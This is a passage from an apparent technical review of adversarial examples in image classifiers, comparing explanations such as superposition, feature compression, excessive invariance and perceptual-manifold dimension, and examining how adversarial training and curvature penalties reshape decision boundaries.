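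The evidence from real networks is less direct, because nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on versions of the ImageNet network ResNet18. These autoencoders rebuild a layer's values from a few active features at a time, and they did so more accurately for more robust versions of the network. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition, but a robust network may retain less detail about each picture, which would also make its values easier to rebuild. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also connects adversarial vulnerability with interference, using toy models and public datasets.

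### Feature compression

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Compression Is the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*, object that comparing adversarial changes with random ones can't explain what is wrong with neural networks, because even the best possible classifier handles random changes better than adversarial ones. They instead compare networks with that classifier.

Their first theorem uses d random points in d dimensions, each with its own class and a length of about √d. The closest two are about √(2d) apart, so a classifier that chooses the nearest point withstands any change up to half that distance, or about 39 for d = 3,072. If a linear network instead outputs exactly 1 for a point's own class and 0 for all the others, its weights for each class must be perpendicular to the d − 1 points of the other classes, which leaves only one direction. A random point's component along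 any one direction is typically about 1, or 1/√d of the point's length, so a change of roughly that size is enough to reverse the answer.

The theorem depends largely on the requirement that the other outputs be exactly zero. Without it, a linear network with biases could copy the nearest-point classifier and be just as robust. The theorem therefore shows how an accurate network can be fragile, without showing that every accurate network must be fragile.

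Gao and colleagues measure compression by the cosine of the angle between the network's gradient and the direction to the nearest example of another class. If the gradient stays roughly the same length, this cosine gives the network's tolerance as a share of the best possible tolerance. In 18 trained linear networks with 12 inputs, the average tolerance was 0.36, close to the theoretical prediction of 0.33.

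The test on ImageNet is much weaker. It used four photographs of English springers, each paired with the most similar photograph of an Afghan hound. The predicted tolerances were 3.5% to 8.1% of half the distance between the two photographs, and the attacks needed 6.1% to 8.3%. All four attacks had nearly the same length, between 5.80 and 5.87, so the attack's settings may have determined that length. Half the pixel distance between two dog photographs is also a poor estimate of the smallest change that would make a person see another breed.

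### Predictions about transfer, dimension and data

The explanations have different implications for whether one network's adversarial examples fool another, how vulnerability depends on dimension, and whether more data of the same kind would help.

| Explanation | Transfer between networks | Effect of dimension | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration on the manifold | No clear prediction | Errors come closer as 1/√n at a fixed error rate | Helps only by lowering the error rate |
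| Leaving the manifold | No clear prediction | More ways off the manifold as codimension grows | Little, if the data stay on the manifold |
| Useful but fragile patterns | Common, if networks learn the same patterns | None in itself | Little, since the patterns are real |
| Bugs of one network | Rare | None in itself | Helps where overfitting is the cause |
| Superposition | Common, if networks overlap the same features | Depends on features per inner dimension | None in itself |
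| Feature compression | Common, if networks compress alike | Tolerance can fall to 1/√d of the best possible | Little, even with exponentially many examples |

The evidence on transfer favours a mixture of fragile patterns and bugs. Crawford and colleagues' measurements suggest that longer steps transferred better than the smallest ones in Szegedy and colleagues' tests because a short step is often enough to exploit a bug, while changing a shared pattern takes a longer one.

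Stutz and colleagues found that standard attacks became almost no harder as more training data lowered the test error. This counts against concentration and overfitting as the main causes of adversarial examples in images, because if either were the main cause, attacks should become harder as the test error falls. However, their images were simple, and 40,000 may be too few to reveal a slow improvement.

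Fragile patterns explain the effect of input dimension less well than leftover random weights do. Enlarging an image by copying its pixels adds dimensions but no new patterns, yet Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that networks trained on images enlarged this way were more vulnerable to adversarial examples.

Several of the explanations can hold at once, because fragile patterns are a property of the data, whereas superposition and compression concern what a network does with them. Gorton and Lewis, for example, explain the experiment with relabelled images by proposing that attacks activate interfering combinations of features that are useful on ordinary images. The explanations conflict more over the remedy. The experiments of Ilyas and colleagues suggest removing fragile patterns from the training data, but Gao and colleagues argue that such a pattern may be part of a robust feature,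 in which case a robust classifier needs to keep it and use the rest of the feature too.

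## Blind spots: large changes the network ignores and noise it accepts

Networks react to irrelevant changes, as adversarial examples show, but they also ignore important ones. Researchers can turn a photograph of a goose into one of a terrier, step by step, while a network keeps classifying it as a goose with almost full confidence.

Some insensitivity is unavoidable. Inside a linear region of a CIFAR-10 network, the logits are Vx + a, where V has only ten rows. Since the input x has 3,072 dimensions, it can move in at least 3,062 independent directions within the region without changing any logit. This is harmless if the movement only adds faint noise, but it is a fault if it changes what the picture shows.

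The same image can be an example of both mistakes. Suppose an image looks like a terrier and the network labels it "goose". It is an ordinary adversarial example when compared with a nearly identical terrier photograph that the network labels correctly, because a tiny change altered the label. When compared with a goose photograph, it shows excessive invariance, because a huge change did not alter the label. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, define both failures and point out that they differ only in which image is used for comparison.

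### Different pictures with identical logits

An ordinary network discards information on the way to its logits, which makes it hard to tell what it ignored. Jacobsen and colleagues built an ImageNet classifier that discards nothing. It converts an image into a list of as many numbers as the image contains, and the image can be recovered from that list. The first 1,000 numbers are the logits, and the rest don't affect the classification. Its error rate was 29.5%, similar to the 30.4% of ResNet18, a standard network.

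They then combined the logits of one photograph with the ignored numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same logits as the first, and therefore the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes. A gradient search found similar images for ResNet-152, an ordinary network, so the invertible design was not responsible.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training loss, which rewards a network for extracting enough information to predict the label, but not for using everything in the picture that bears on the label. To show this, they added a single pixel to each MNIST digit, in a position that revealed the class. A standard network made no errors on the training images, but its error rate was 73.8% on test digits without the extra pixel. When the clue was a background texture that no longer matched the digit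 at test time, the error rate was 87.8%.

A modified loss discourages the invertible network from leaving class information in the ignored numbers. It reduced the network's error from 57.1% to 34.7% in the pixel test and from 73.7% to 60.0% in the texture test.

### When resistance to small changes goes too far

Making a network ignore all changes up to a certain size can also make it ignore meaningful ones. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reported that networks trained to resist small changes were more vulnerable to meaningful ones than undefended networks. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, explain that pixel distance is a poor measure of how much an image's meaning has changed. In one of their ImageNet examples, replacing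 a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the image by a Euclidean distance of 19, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible, so a network that ignores every change of that size must also ignore the replacement.

They tested this on MNIST by altering digits within a max-norm limit and asking 40 people to label the results. With a limit of 0.3, an automated method changed people's answer for 21% of the digits. On digits whose label had changed, an undefended network agreed with the new human label 33% of the time, while a network trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 never agreed with it.

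Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network proven to keep its correct label for at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. The network agreed with people on only 63% of the automated examples and 12% of those one of the researchers drew by hand. The proof correctly describes the network, but it assumes that the true label never changes within that limit.

Such networks can still do well on ordinary test digits because the dataset contains few cases that expose their blind spots. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST and is hard for an attacker to change, although it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. The evidence is weaker for photographs. The usual perturbation limit on CIFAR-10, 8/255, is less than a tenth of the limit in the MNIST guarantee, and Tramèr and colleagues suspect excessive invariance mainly in defences designed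 to resist perturbations of up to 32/255.

### Level-set traversal

The methods described so far need an invertible network or simple images such as digits. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) found a way to explore ordinary networks using only their gradients, in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*. A level set is the set of all inputs that receive the same confidence for a given class. It is always at right angles to the gradient of that confidence, so a small step at right angles to the gradient hardly changes the confidence.

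The algorithm starts from a source image, such as a goose, and moves toward a target image, such as a terrier. At each step it

1. computes the difference Δ between the target and the current image,
2. computes the gradient g of the loss for "goose" and removes the part of Δ that lies along it, leaving Δ − (g · Δ / |g|²) g,
3. moves 1% of the way along what is left,
4. changes each coordinate by at most 0.002 to lower the loss and so restore any lost confidence,
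5. stops if the confidence has fallen more than 0.2 below its starting value.

If the corrections were negligible, 400 steps would leave 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or 1.8%, of the original difference. The second step removes one direction out of 150,528, so it usually slows progress only a little.

Balasubramanian and colleagues ran the algorithm on about 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with five targets from other classes. They compared two standard networks, a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer called DeiT-S, with versions adversarially trained to resist changes of 4/255. The table gives the root-mean-square (RMS) and max-norm distances between the final image and the target, and the average confidence in the source class. Each triangle has the source image and two final images as its corners.

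| Network (Balasubramanian and colleagues) | RMS distance to target | Max-norm distance to target | Confidence at source | Confidence along straight lines | Confidence across triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 0.008 | 0.046 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.029 | 0.746 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, standard | 0.011 | 0.116 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
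| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.046 | 0.821 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

For the standard ResNet-50, the final image differs from the terrier photograph by about two brightness levels per value, so it is also an adversarial example of the terrier. The new finding is that the whole straight line from the goose to this image stays in the "goose" region. When Balasubramanian and colleagues instead used a standard targeted attack to make the network classify a terrier photograph as "goose", the confidence dropped to nearly zero partway along the line from the attacked image to a real goose. They describe the confident region around a photograph as star-like, with a spike toward images of every other class they tried. The confidence collapses even slightly past the end of a spike.

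They also conclude that adversarial training makes under-sensitivity worse, but the table only partly supports this. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 was much more confident across the triangles than the standard one, even though it was less confident at the source. The transformer's confidence fell across the triangles, roughly in line with its lower confidence at the source. For both designs, the algorithm's final images were about four times as far from the target after adversarial training, and the transformer's had visible traces of the source. On CIFAR-10, the final images of three adversarially trained networks were five to six times as far from the target as those of a standard network. Adversarial training seems to make the spikes shorter and, in some networks, to fill in the space between them.

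### Connected paths in untrained networks

Long confident paths may be common in high dimensions, whether or not the network has learned anything. In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) took two photographs of the same class and found the point on the straight line between them where the loss was highest. They moved that point at right angles to the line until its loss was low, then connected it to both photographs. This path had one slight bend, and the loss along it was almost zero, apart from small bumps that they could remove by repeating the procedure.

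They could also connect a real golf ball to a picture of a revolver that an attack had altered so that the network classified it as a golf ball, but the path needed more bends. The highest loss on the straight line between two images, averaged over 5,000 pairs of each kind, was 5.82 for a real and an adversarial image and 2.27 for two real ones. This fits the drop in confidence that Balasubramanian and colleagues saw with targeted attacks. Balasubramanian and colleagues' algorithm avoids these high-loss barriers because it starts inside the source region and never leaves it.

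Vrabel and colleagues also found a low-loss path of four straight segments in a network with random weights. To explain this, they imagine dividing the input space into small cubes and labelling each by the network's output there. In 3,072 dimensions, every cube shares a face with 6,144 others, so even if the labels were random and independent, cubes with the same label would almost certainly form connected chains. Vrabel and colleagues present this as a conjecture because a real network's outputs at neighbouring points are not independent. If it is right, we can learn little about what training does just from finding that regions are connected, and their size and shape matter more.

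### Perceptual manifolds

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* tries to measure the size of these regions by their dimension. It defines a network's perceptual manifold for a class as all images with valid pixel values that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9. It claims that these manifolds have vastly more dimensions than the sets of images people would put in the same classes, and that this is why adversarial examples exist.

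Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli sample a manifold by starting from uniform random noise, taking gradient steps that raise the probability of the class, and clipping the pixels to the valid range after each step. They stop as soon as the probability passes 0.9. They then use up to a million such images per class to estimate the manifold's dimension in two ways.

The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal directions:

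participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If ten variances are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is 10. If all 3,072 are equal, it is 3,072.

The two-nearest-neighbours (2NN) method estimates dimension from the ratio of each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour to its distance to its nearest. In d dimensions, this ratio exceeds μ with probability μ⁻ᵈ. In two dimensions, it exceeds 2 a quarter of the time, but in 500 dimensions it exceeds 1.01 less than 1% of the time. The number of samples needed for a reliable estimate grows exponentially with the dimension, so the 2NN figures for networks are lower bounds.

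For comparison, Salvatore and colleagues applied the same measures to natural photographs of each class, which stand in for the images people would recognise.

| Network and images (Salvatore and colleagues) | Participation ratio, network | Participation ratio, photographs | 2NN, network | 2NN, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, CIFAR-10 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
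| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", 32 × 32 pixels | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
| CLIP, scenes such as bedrooms, 224 × 224 pixels | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | over 130,000 | about 20 | not measured | not measured |

CLIP is an OpenAI model that converts images and text into lists of numbers and compares an image with a phrase by the cosine of the angle between their lists. Salvatore and colleagues counted an image as part of CLIP's manifold for a phrase if this cosine was at least 0.6. The manifolds for "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg" and "a photo of a bedroom" had practically the same dimensions, and all the samples looked like noise.

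However, ordinary photographs score only about 0.3 for a simple description, and white noise about 0.25. A typical photograph of a cat is therefore outside CLIP's manifold for "cat" under this definition. The gibberish result shows that the search can push noise to an extreme score for almost any phrase, but it doesn't describe the region in which CLIP handles normal images.

### From dimension to distance

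Salvatore and colleagues argue that a higher-dimensional manifold fills more of the input space, so any image is closer to it. They work this out for a d-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre in a D-dimensional cube. The average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Two random points differ by an average squared distance of 1/6 per coordinate. In the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, nothing reduces this gap, which gives the first term. In the other d directions, the ellipsoid extends toward the point by about R, which gives the second.

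For D = 3,072, the first term falls from 510 at d = 10 to 2 at d = 3,060. In simulations with radii between 6 and 30, the total fell from about 500 to about 50.

The distance depends on the radii as well as the dimension, as Salvatore and colleagues acknowledge. If d = 3,072 but R = 1, the squared distance is 468, not much less than the 512 between two random points. They chose the radii to match their estimate of the volume of a standard network's manifold, so the ellipsoid is large by assumption. Even then, a squared distance of 50 means a distance of about 7, many times the length of a typical adversarial change on CIFAR-10. The model shows how dimension can affect the distance, but it doesn't explain why the boundary is so close to real photographs.

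### Eighteen networks compared

If the argument is right, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional manifolds. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with robust accuracies from 0% to above 70% at a max-norm distance of 8/255. The participation ratio, averaged over the ten classes, fell clearly as robust accuracy rose. It was still about 250 for the most robust networks, and their 2NN estimate was about 150, compared with 24 for photographs. The participation ratio also fell as robust accuracy rose on ImageNet.

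Samples from the standard network looked like white noise. A network with 43% robust accuracy still had participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, and its samples were unrecognisable. Some samples from a network with 71% robust accuracy looked like horses, dogs and deer. These came from the classes with the lowest ratios, between 80 and 140. Even so, the main directions of variation in the robust networks' samples matched those of photographs only slightly better than chance.

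The average squared distance from random noise to the lowest-dimensional manifolds was about 600, and it fell toward zero for the highest-dimensional ones. Distances from photographs were slightly shorter and correlated strongly with those from noise.

### Does the starting noise determine the dimension?

Uniform noise varies equally in every direction, so its true participation ratio is 3,072. A finite sample gives a lower estimate. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derived an approximate formula for this error. When the data include every pixel, it becomes

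1/estimate ≈ 1/(number of samples) + 1/(true value)

A million images of pure noise would then score about 3,063 on CIFAR-10 and 130,800 at ImageNet size, close to the 3,060 and 130,000 that Salvatore and colleagues report for standard networks.

The match arises because the search stops at the first image that passes the threshold, which for a standard network is very close to the starting noise. The samples therefore have almost the same participation ratio as noise. The measurement shows that nearly any noise image is close to an image that the network confidently classifies as "cat", but we can infer little else from it about the shape of the "cat" region. Dimension and distance are also not independent measurements, because a search that has to move an image farther has more opportunity to replace the noise with patterns that the samples share, which lowers the ratio.

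A low participation ratio doesn't prove that a region is small. Uniform noise has a variance of 1/12 in every direction. Suppose the search keeps this noise and adds a variance of 25.6 in each of ten directions. The ratio falls to about 40, although the samples still vary in all 3,072 directions. Confidence varies continuously, so any image above the threshold has a small ball of images around it that are also above it. Every perceptual manifold that contains such an image therefore has all 3,072 dimensions in the strict mathematical sense. Neither measure estimates volume, which is needed to show that a network accepts exponentially many more images than people do.

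*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) starts the search from a training image of another class instead of from noise, and restricts it to a random flat slice through that image. Two flat sets in a D-dimensional space generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least D, as a line and a plane do in a room. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so if slices of 20 dimensions are just large enough to reach the "cat" region, its effective dimension is 3,072 − 20 = 3,052. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the paper reports an effective dimension above 3,000 for every class.

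This supports the high figure for standard networks but leaves the same ambiguity about cause. Fawzi and colleagues' theorem implies that if the boundary is flat and close, a random 31-dimensional slice should reach it within about ten times the margin. A short margin could therefore produce a high effective dimension rather than result from it.

### What the comparisons between networks support

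The search started from the same noise for all 18 networks, so the noise cannot explain the differences between them. The robust networks differ in what they accept with high confidence. The search has to go further for them, and it produces smoother, occasionally recognisable pictures.

The size of the difference is less certain because the procedure did not treat all networks alike. For most CIFAR-10 test images that they classify correctly, robust networks have a confidence of only 60% to 70%, while standard networks often have 95% or more. A threshold of 0.9 therefore selects unusually extreme images for a robust network and fairly ordinary ones for a standard network. Salvatore and colleagues also sometimes added noise or momentum to the search, mostly for the more robust networks, and left out networks whose gradients were hard to follow. Setting the threshold relative to each network's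 usual confidence, and continuing the search well past it, would show how much of the trend depends on these choices.

Fort and colleagues found the opposite trend among networks of other kinds. Networks with higher-dimensional regions tended to be more accurate and to better resist Gaussian noise and 15 common kinds of image corruption. Training on more images raised the dimension, and training on random labels lowered it. Averaging several networks, however, improved performance but lowered the dimension. Both trends may be correct, because corruptions are not adversarial attacks and the two studies measure dimension differently. But a low dimension can't be a general sign of a better network. Fort and Ganguli wrote both papers, yet the 2026 paper does not discuss the earlier result.

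Robustness also does not always require a low dimension. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier, which classified artificial images only by whether their right half was black or white, had no adversarial examples, and its boundary was about 35 from every image in the dataset. But slightly brightening the right half of a noise image is enough to make the classifier label it "white" with high confidence. Such samples would keep nearly all the variation of the noise, so their participation ratio would be close to the full 10,000. They are close to noise and far from the data, and only the distance from the data matters for robust accuracy.

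Salvatore and colleagues claim in their title that solving adversarial examples "requires" solving the mismatch in dimension, but a correlation across 18 networks can't establish that. Adversarial training could be a common cause. It pushes the boundary away from the training images, which raises robust accuracy, and it may also make noise harder to turn into a confident example of a class, which would lower the measured dimension. Salvatore and colleagues point out that nobody had trained these networks to have low-dimensional manifolds. This makes the trend more interesting, but it also means no experiment has changed the dimension alone. A direct test would train a network to reject confident noise without using adversarial examples near the photographs, and then measure its robust accuracy. Hein and colleagues' ACET method comes close to this. It also made networks less confident on adversarial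 examples, which is encouraging, but lowering confidence in a wrong answer doesn't raise robust accuracy.

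## How adversarial training reshapes the decision boundary

Adversarial training is the most reliable known way to move the decision boundary away from the data. It trains a network on correctly labelled inputs that an attack has altered to raise the loss. The alterations amount to only a few brightness levels, but training on them makes the loss around each image much flatter. If the attack used in training is too weak, the network may become harder to attack with gradients while the boundary stays as close to the data as before.

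### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss on the training examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form, which counts the highest loss that any permitted change to an example can cause:

minimise over θ: the average over all (x, y) of max loss(θ, x + δ, y), with the maximum over all changes δ no larger than ε

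Here θ stands for the weights, y is the correct label of x, and the size of δ is usually its max norm. If this average were close to zero, almost no permitted change to a training example would make the network misclassify it. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so practical methods approximate it with an attack.

Adversarial training can reduce the tilt of the tilted classifier, which has the score x₁ + k x₂ and the training examples (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Ordinary training never changes k, because x₂ is zero in both examples. If k is 10 and an attacker may change each coordinate by up to 0.1, the worst change moves (1, 0) to (0.9, −0.1), where the score is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 and the classifier is wrong. Since x₂ is no longer zero, the loss has a gradient with respect to k, and training on this point lowers k.

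Goodfellow and colleagues showed that in logistic regression, if each input value can change by at most ε, the worst change lowers the score of the correct class by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Adversarial training subtracts this amount from the score before computing the loss, so weights in directions without data raise the loss without helping classification. An ordinary weight penalty has a similar effect, but it remains even when the classifier is confident about the worst-case input, whereas the adversarial penalty fades.

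### Training with a single gradient step

The cheapest approximation to the inner maximum is a single FGSM step. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks to minimise

0.5 × loss(x) + 0.5 × loss(x + ε sign(g))

where g is the gradient of the loss at x. They recomputed the altered images throughout training, so the attack always targeted the current network. On MNIST, the error rate of a maxout network under FGSM with ε = 0.25 fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network was still very confident in its remaining errors, at 81.4% on average. Errors on ordinary digits became rarer too. A network with 1,600 units per layer had a test error of 1.14% without adversarial training and 0.78% with it.

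Training on random noise of the same size did not work as a substitute for adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network on digits with every pixel randomly moved up or down by ε, and another on digits with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε added to each pixel. Under FGSM, the networks' error rates were 86.2% and 90.4%, about the same as with no protection. Random changes mostly cancel out, so a noisy image is seldom harder to classify than the original.

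The drop in the error rate to 17.9% may overstate the improvement, because the test used the same attack as the training. Adversarial examples made for the original network caused errors in the adversarially trained network 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than examples made for that network itself. An attack that uses a network's own gradients should cause more errors than one that uses another network's, so perhaps the adversarially trained network's gradients no longer reliably showed which changes to an input would cause errors.

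### The PGD inner loop

Mądry and colleagues approximated the inner maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several smaller steps. For each CIFAR-10 training image, with a limit of 8 brightness levels out of 255, their method

1. starts at a random point within 8 levels of the original in every coordinate,
2. computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image,
3. moves every coordinate by 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss,
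4. returns any coordinate that has moved more than 8 levels from the original to the edge of the permitted range,
5. repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has taken seven steps,
6. updates the weights to lower the loss on the final image, with its correct label.

The fourth step is the projection. Seven steps of 2 levels add up to 14, so a coordinate that starts near one edge of its 16-level range can move almost to the other edge. Each weight update needs about eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training.

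Danskin's theorem gives a reason to update the weights using the attacked image. If the loss is smooth and the attack finds the exact worst-case input, the gradient at that input gives a direction for changing the weights that lowers the maximum loss. The theorem doesn't strictly apply in practice, because ReLU networks aren't smooth and attacks only approximate the maximum, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

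PGD could still miss a permitted change that raises the loss much more than the ones it finds. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, far apart and in nearly perpendicular directions, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. The team concluded that other attacks that use only gradients would probably not do much better.

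The CIFAR-10 network trained this way correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. Its gradients passed the check that the FGSM-trained network had narrowly failed. The network was 86.0% accurate on adversarial images made for an ordinarily trained copy, and 50.0% accurate under a direct attack with the same number of steps as the one used on the copy.

A small convolutional network learned to classify ordinary MNIST digits well, but after PGD training it gave the same answer for every digit. Mądry and colleagues explain this using the example of points that a straight line can separate. If each point becomes the centre of a square that must lie entirely on one side of the boundary, the line cuts through some of the squares, so a more complicated boundary is needed.

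### Boundary cross-sections and the Hessian

Adversarial training makes the decision boundary simpler close to an individual image. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) continued training already trained ResNet-18 networks on adversarial examples, for 20 passes through CIFAR-10 or 10 through SVHN. Starting from trained networks let them separate the effect of the adversarial examples from the other effects of training. They made the examples with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly replaces the network with its linear approximation and steps to the nearest boundary of that approximation.

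They then drew the decision regions in a plane through a test image, with one axis perpendicular to the nearest boundary and the other in a random direction. After the extra training, the boundary was farther from the image, flatter and more regular.

To measure the change, they computed the Hessian of the loss, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the pixel values. Its eigenvalues give the curvature along 3,072 perpendicular directions for a CIFAR-10 image. If they are all zero, the gradient stays the same as the image moves. In a ReLU network, a Hessian computed at a single point would miss the bends at the borders between linear regions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore compared gradients a finite distance h apart:

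Hz ≈ (gradient at x + hz − gradient at x) / h

where z is the direction of interest. Averaged over 100 test images, the original network had a few large eigenvalues and many small ones. The extra training greatly reduced the large ones.

The attack results fit a flatter loss. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under changes of up to 4/255.

| Attack (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues) | Original network | After adversarial fine-tuning |
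|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

A twenty-step attack fooled the original network far more often than a one-step attack, because the gradient changed from step to step. On the fine-tuned network, the difference was only about four percentage points. The fine-tuned network is harder to fool, but simple attacks can still succeed.

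### How curvature limits the margin

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also proved how slope and curvature together limit the margin, on the assumption that the loss near an image is a quadratic function. Let c be the loss gap, which is how much the loss must rise before the answer changes. Let g be the length of the gradient and ν the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. The margin is then at least

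(g/ν) × (√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1)

and at most the same expression with g replaced by the part of the gradient that lies along the most curved direction. If the gradient points exactly in that direction, the two limits are equal and give the margin itself. As ν approaches zero, the expression approaches c/g, the usual result for a straight slope.

Take a loss gap of 1 and a gradient that lies along the most curved direction.

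| Slope g | Curvature ν | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.59 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.71 |

Raising the curvature from 0 to 4 halves the margin, since (1/4) × (√9 − 1) = 0.5. Halving the slope doubles the margin when the curvature is 0, but increases it only slightly when the curvature is 4. The last row shows how a gradient-based test can miss a nearby boundary. The slope at the image is zero, so a gradient attack that starts there has no direction to follow, yet the boundary is closer than it would be with a slope of 1 and no curvature.

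In real networks, the gradient points largely along the most curved direction. On CIFAR-10, the cosine of the angle between them averaged 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 after, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. At 0.43, the case with slope 1 and curvature 4 has a margin between 0.50 and 0.61, so the limits are still fairly tight. The quadratic assumption is a bigger concern, because real loss surfaces may not stay quadratic all the way to the boundary.

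### A test of cause

Lower curvature might be a side effect of adversarial training, with something else doing the protecting. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this by training for low curvature without any adversarial examples. Their method, CURE, adds a penalty proportional to

|gradient at x + hz − gradient at x|²

with z along the sign of the gradient, where the curvature tends to be high. They applied it for 20 passes to networks that had already finished ordinary training. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with attacks of 20 PGD steps and changes of up to 8/255.

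| Training (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues) | ResNet-18, unaltered | ResNet-18, attacked | Wide ResNet, unaltered | Wide ResNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| Curvature penalty | 81.2% | 36.3% | 83.1% | 41.4% |
| Adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% | 87.3% | 45.8% |

The penalty alone gave the ResNet-18 most of the protection that adversarial training did. It did not seem to work by hiding the gradient, since 100 PGD steps lowered the wide network's accuracy only to 41.1%, and a gradient-free attack did no better.

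Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, retested the method with stronger attacks. Under these attacks, a network trained with the curvature penalty was 37.6% accurate, compared with 44.5% for an adversarially trained one. In their own implementations of both methods, which used a smooth activation function, the figures were 45.4% and 48.8%. The penalty therefore makes networks more robust, but somewhat less so than adversarial training.

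Qin and colleagues used a different measure of how far the loss is from straight. Their local linearity measure γ is the largest error that the linear approximation makes anywhere within the permitted range:

γ = max |loss(x + δ) − loss(x) − g · δ|

where g is now the gradient itself. The increase in the loss can never exceed |g · δ| + γ, so a network is safe if both terms are small. They trained networks with a penalty on both, using only two gradient steps per update to find the worst approximation error. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255, this gave 47.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training with 30 steps. Training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware.

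Their theory also complicates the test of cause, because a penalty on bending reduces the slope as well. For the usual softmax loss, they proved that, apart from a small approximation error,

|g · δ| ≤ √(2γ/p)

where p is the probability of the correct class. With p = 0.9 and γ = 0.1, no permitted change can have a predicted effect on the loss greater than 0.47. The loss is a curved function of the logits, so it can stay nearly straight over the whole range only if the logits hardly move. CURE therefore probably lowered the slope along with the curvature, and its success doesn't show that curvature matters on its own.

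You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, start from the same property of the softmax loss. If Δ is the change in the logits that an attack causes, the loss on the attacked input is at most

loss(x) + Δ · (gradient with respect to the logits) + ¼ |Δ|²

The factor ¼ holds for every network because the second derivative of the loss with respect to the logits never exceeds ½. Training can therefore control only how the logits move. Minimising this bound instead of the usual loss improved several single-step training methods and produced smoother loss surfaces.

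### Slope, curvature and scale

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to networks being too linear, and expected more nonlinear models to resist attacks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that resistant networks are closer to linear than ordinary ones, a result they called somewhat surprising. The two claims conflict only if both groups mean the same thing by "linear".

In the dot-product argument, the damage depends on the size of the gradient, which measures how steep the loss is. A perfectly linear loss with a tiny slope would be very safe. Linearity makes a steep network easy to attack because the gradient at the image is still approximately correct at the end of the step.

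A linear classifier has the same slope at every image, so it cannot be nearly constant around each training example and still give different examples different answers. A deep network can do both if its slope changes between examples. A robust network is therefore nearly flat within a few brightness levels of an image and strongly nonlinear over the much longer distance from one image to another, which is where the nonlinearity that Goodfellow and colleagues wanted applies. This also explains how Mądry and colleagues can describe the robust boundary as more complicated while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe it as flatter, since the boundary is complicated across the whole dataset but flat locally.

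Measurements in *How Local Is Local Enough?* (Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues, 2026) suggest that "flatter" describes robust networks better than "more linear". The researchers studied image encoders, the part of a network that turns an image into a list of features before the final classification. They moved images in random directions and recorded the distance at which the features first differed from the linear prediction by more than 10% in size or direction. In seven normally trained encoders, the median distance was between 0.05 and 0.31 brightness levels per pixel value, mostly less than the error from rounding an image to 256 levels.

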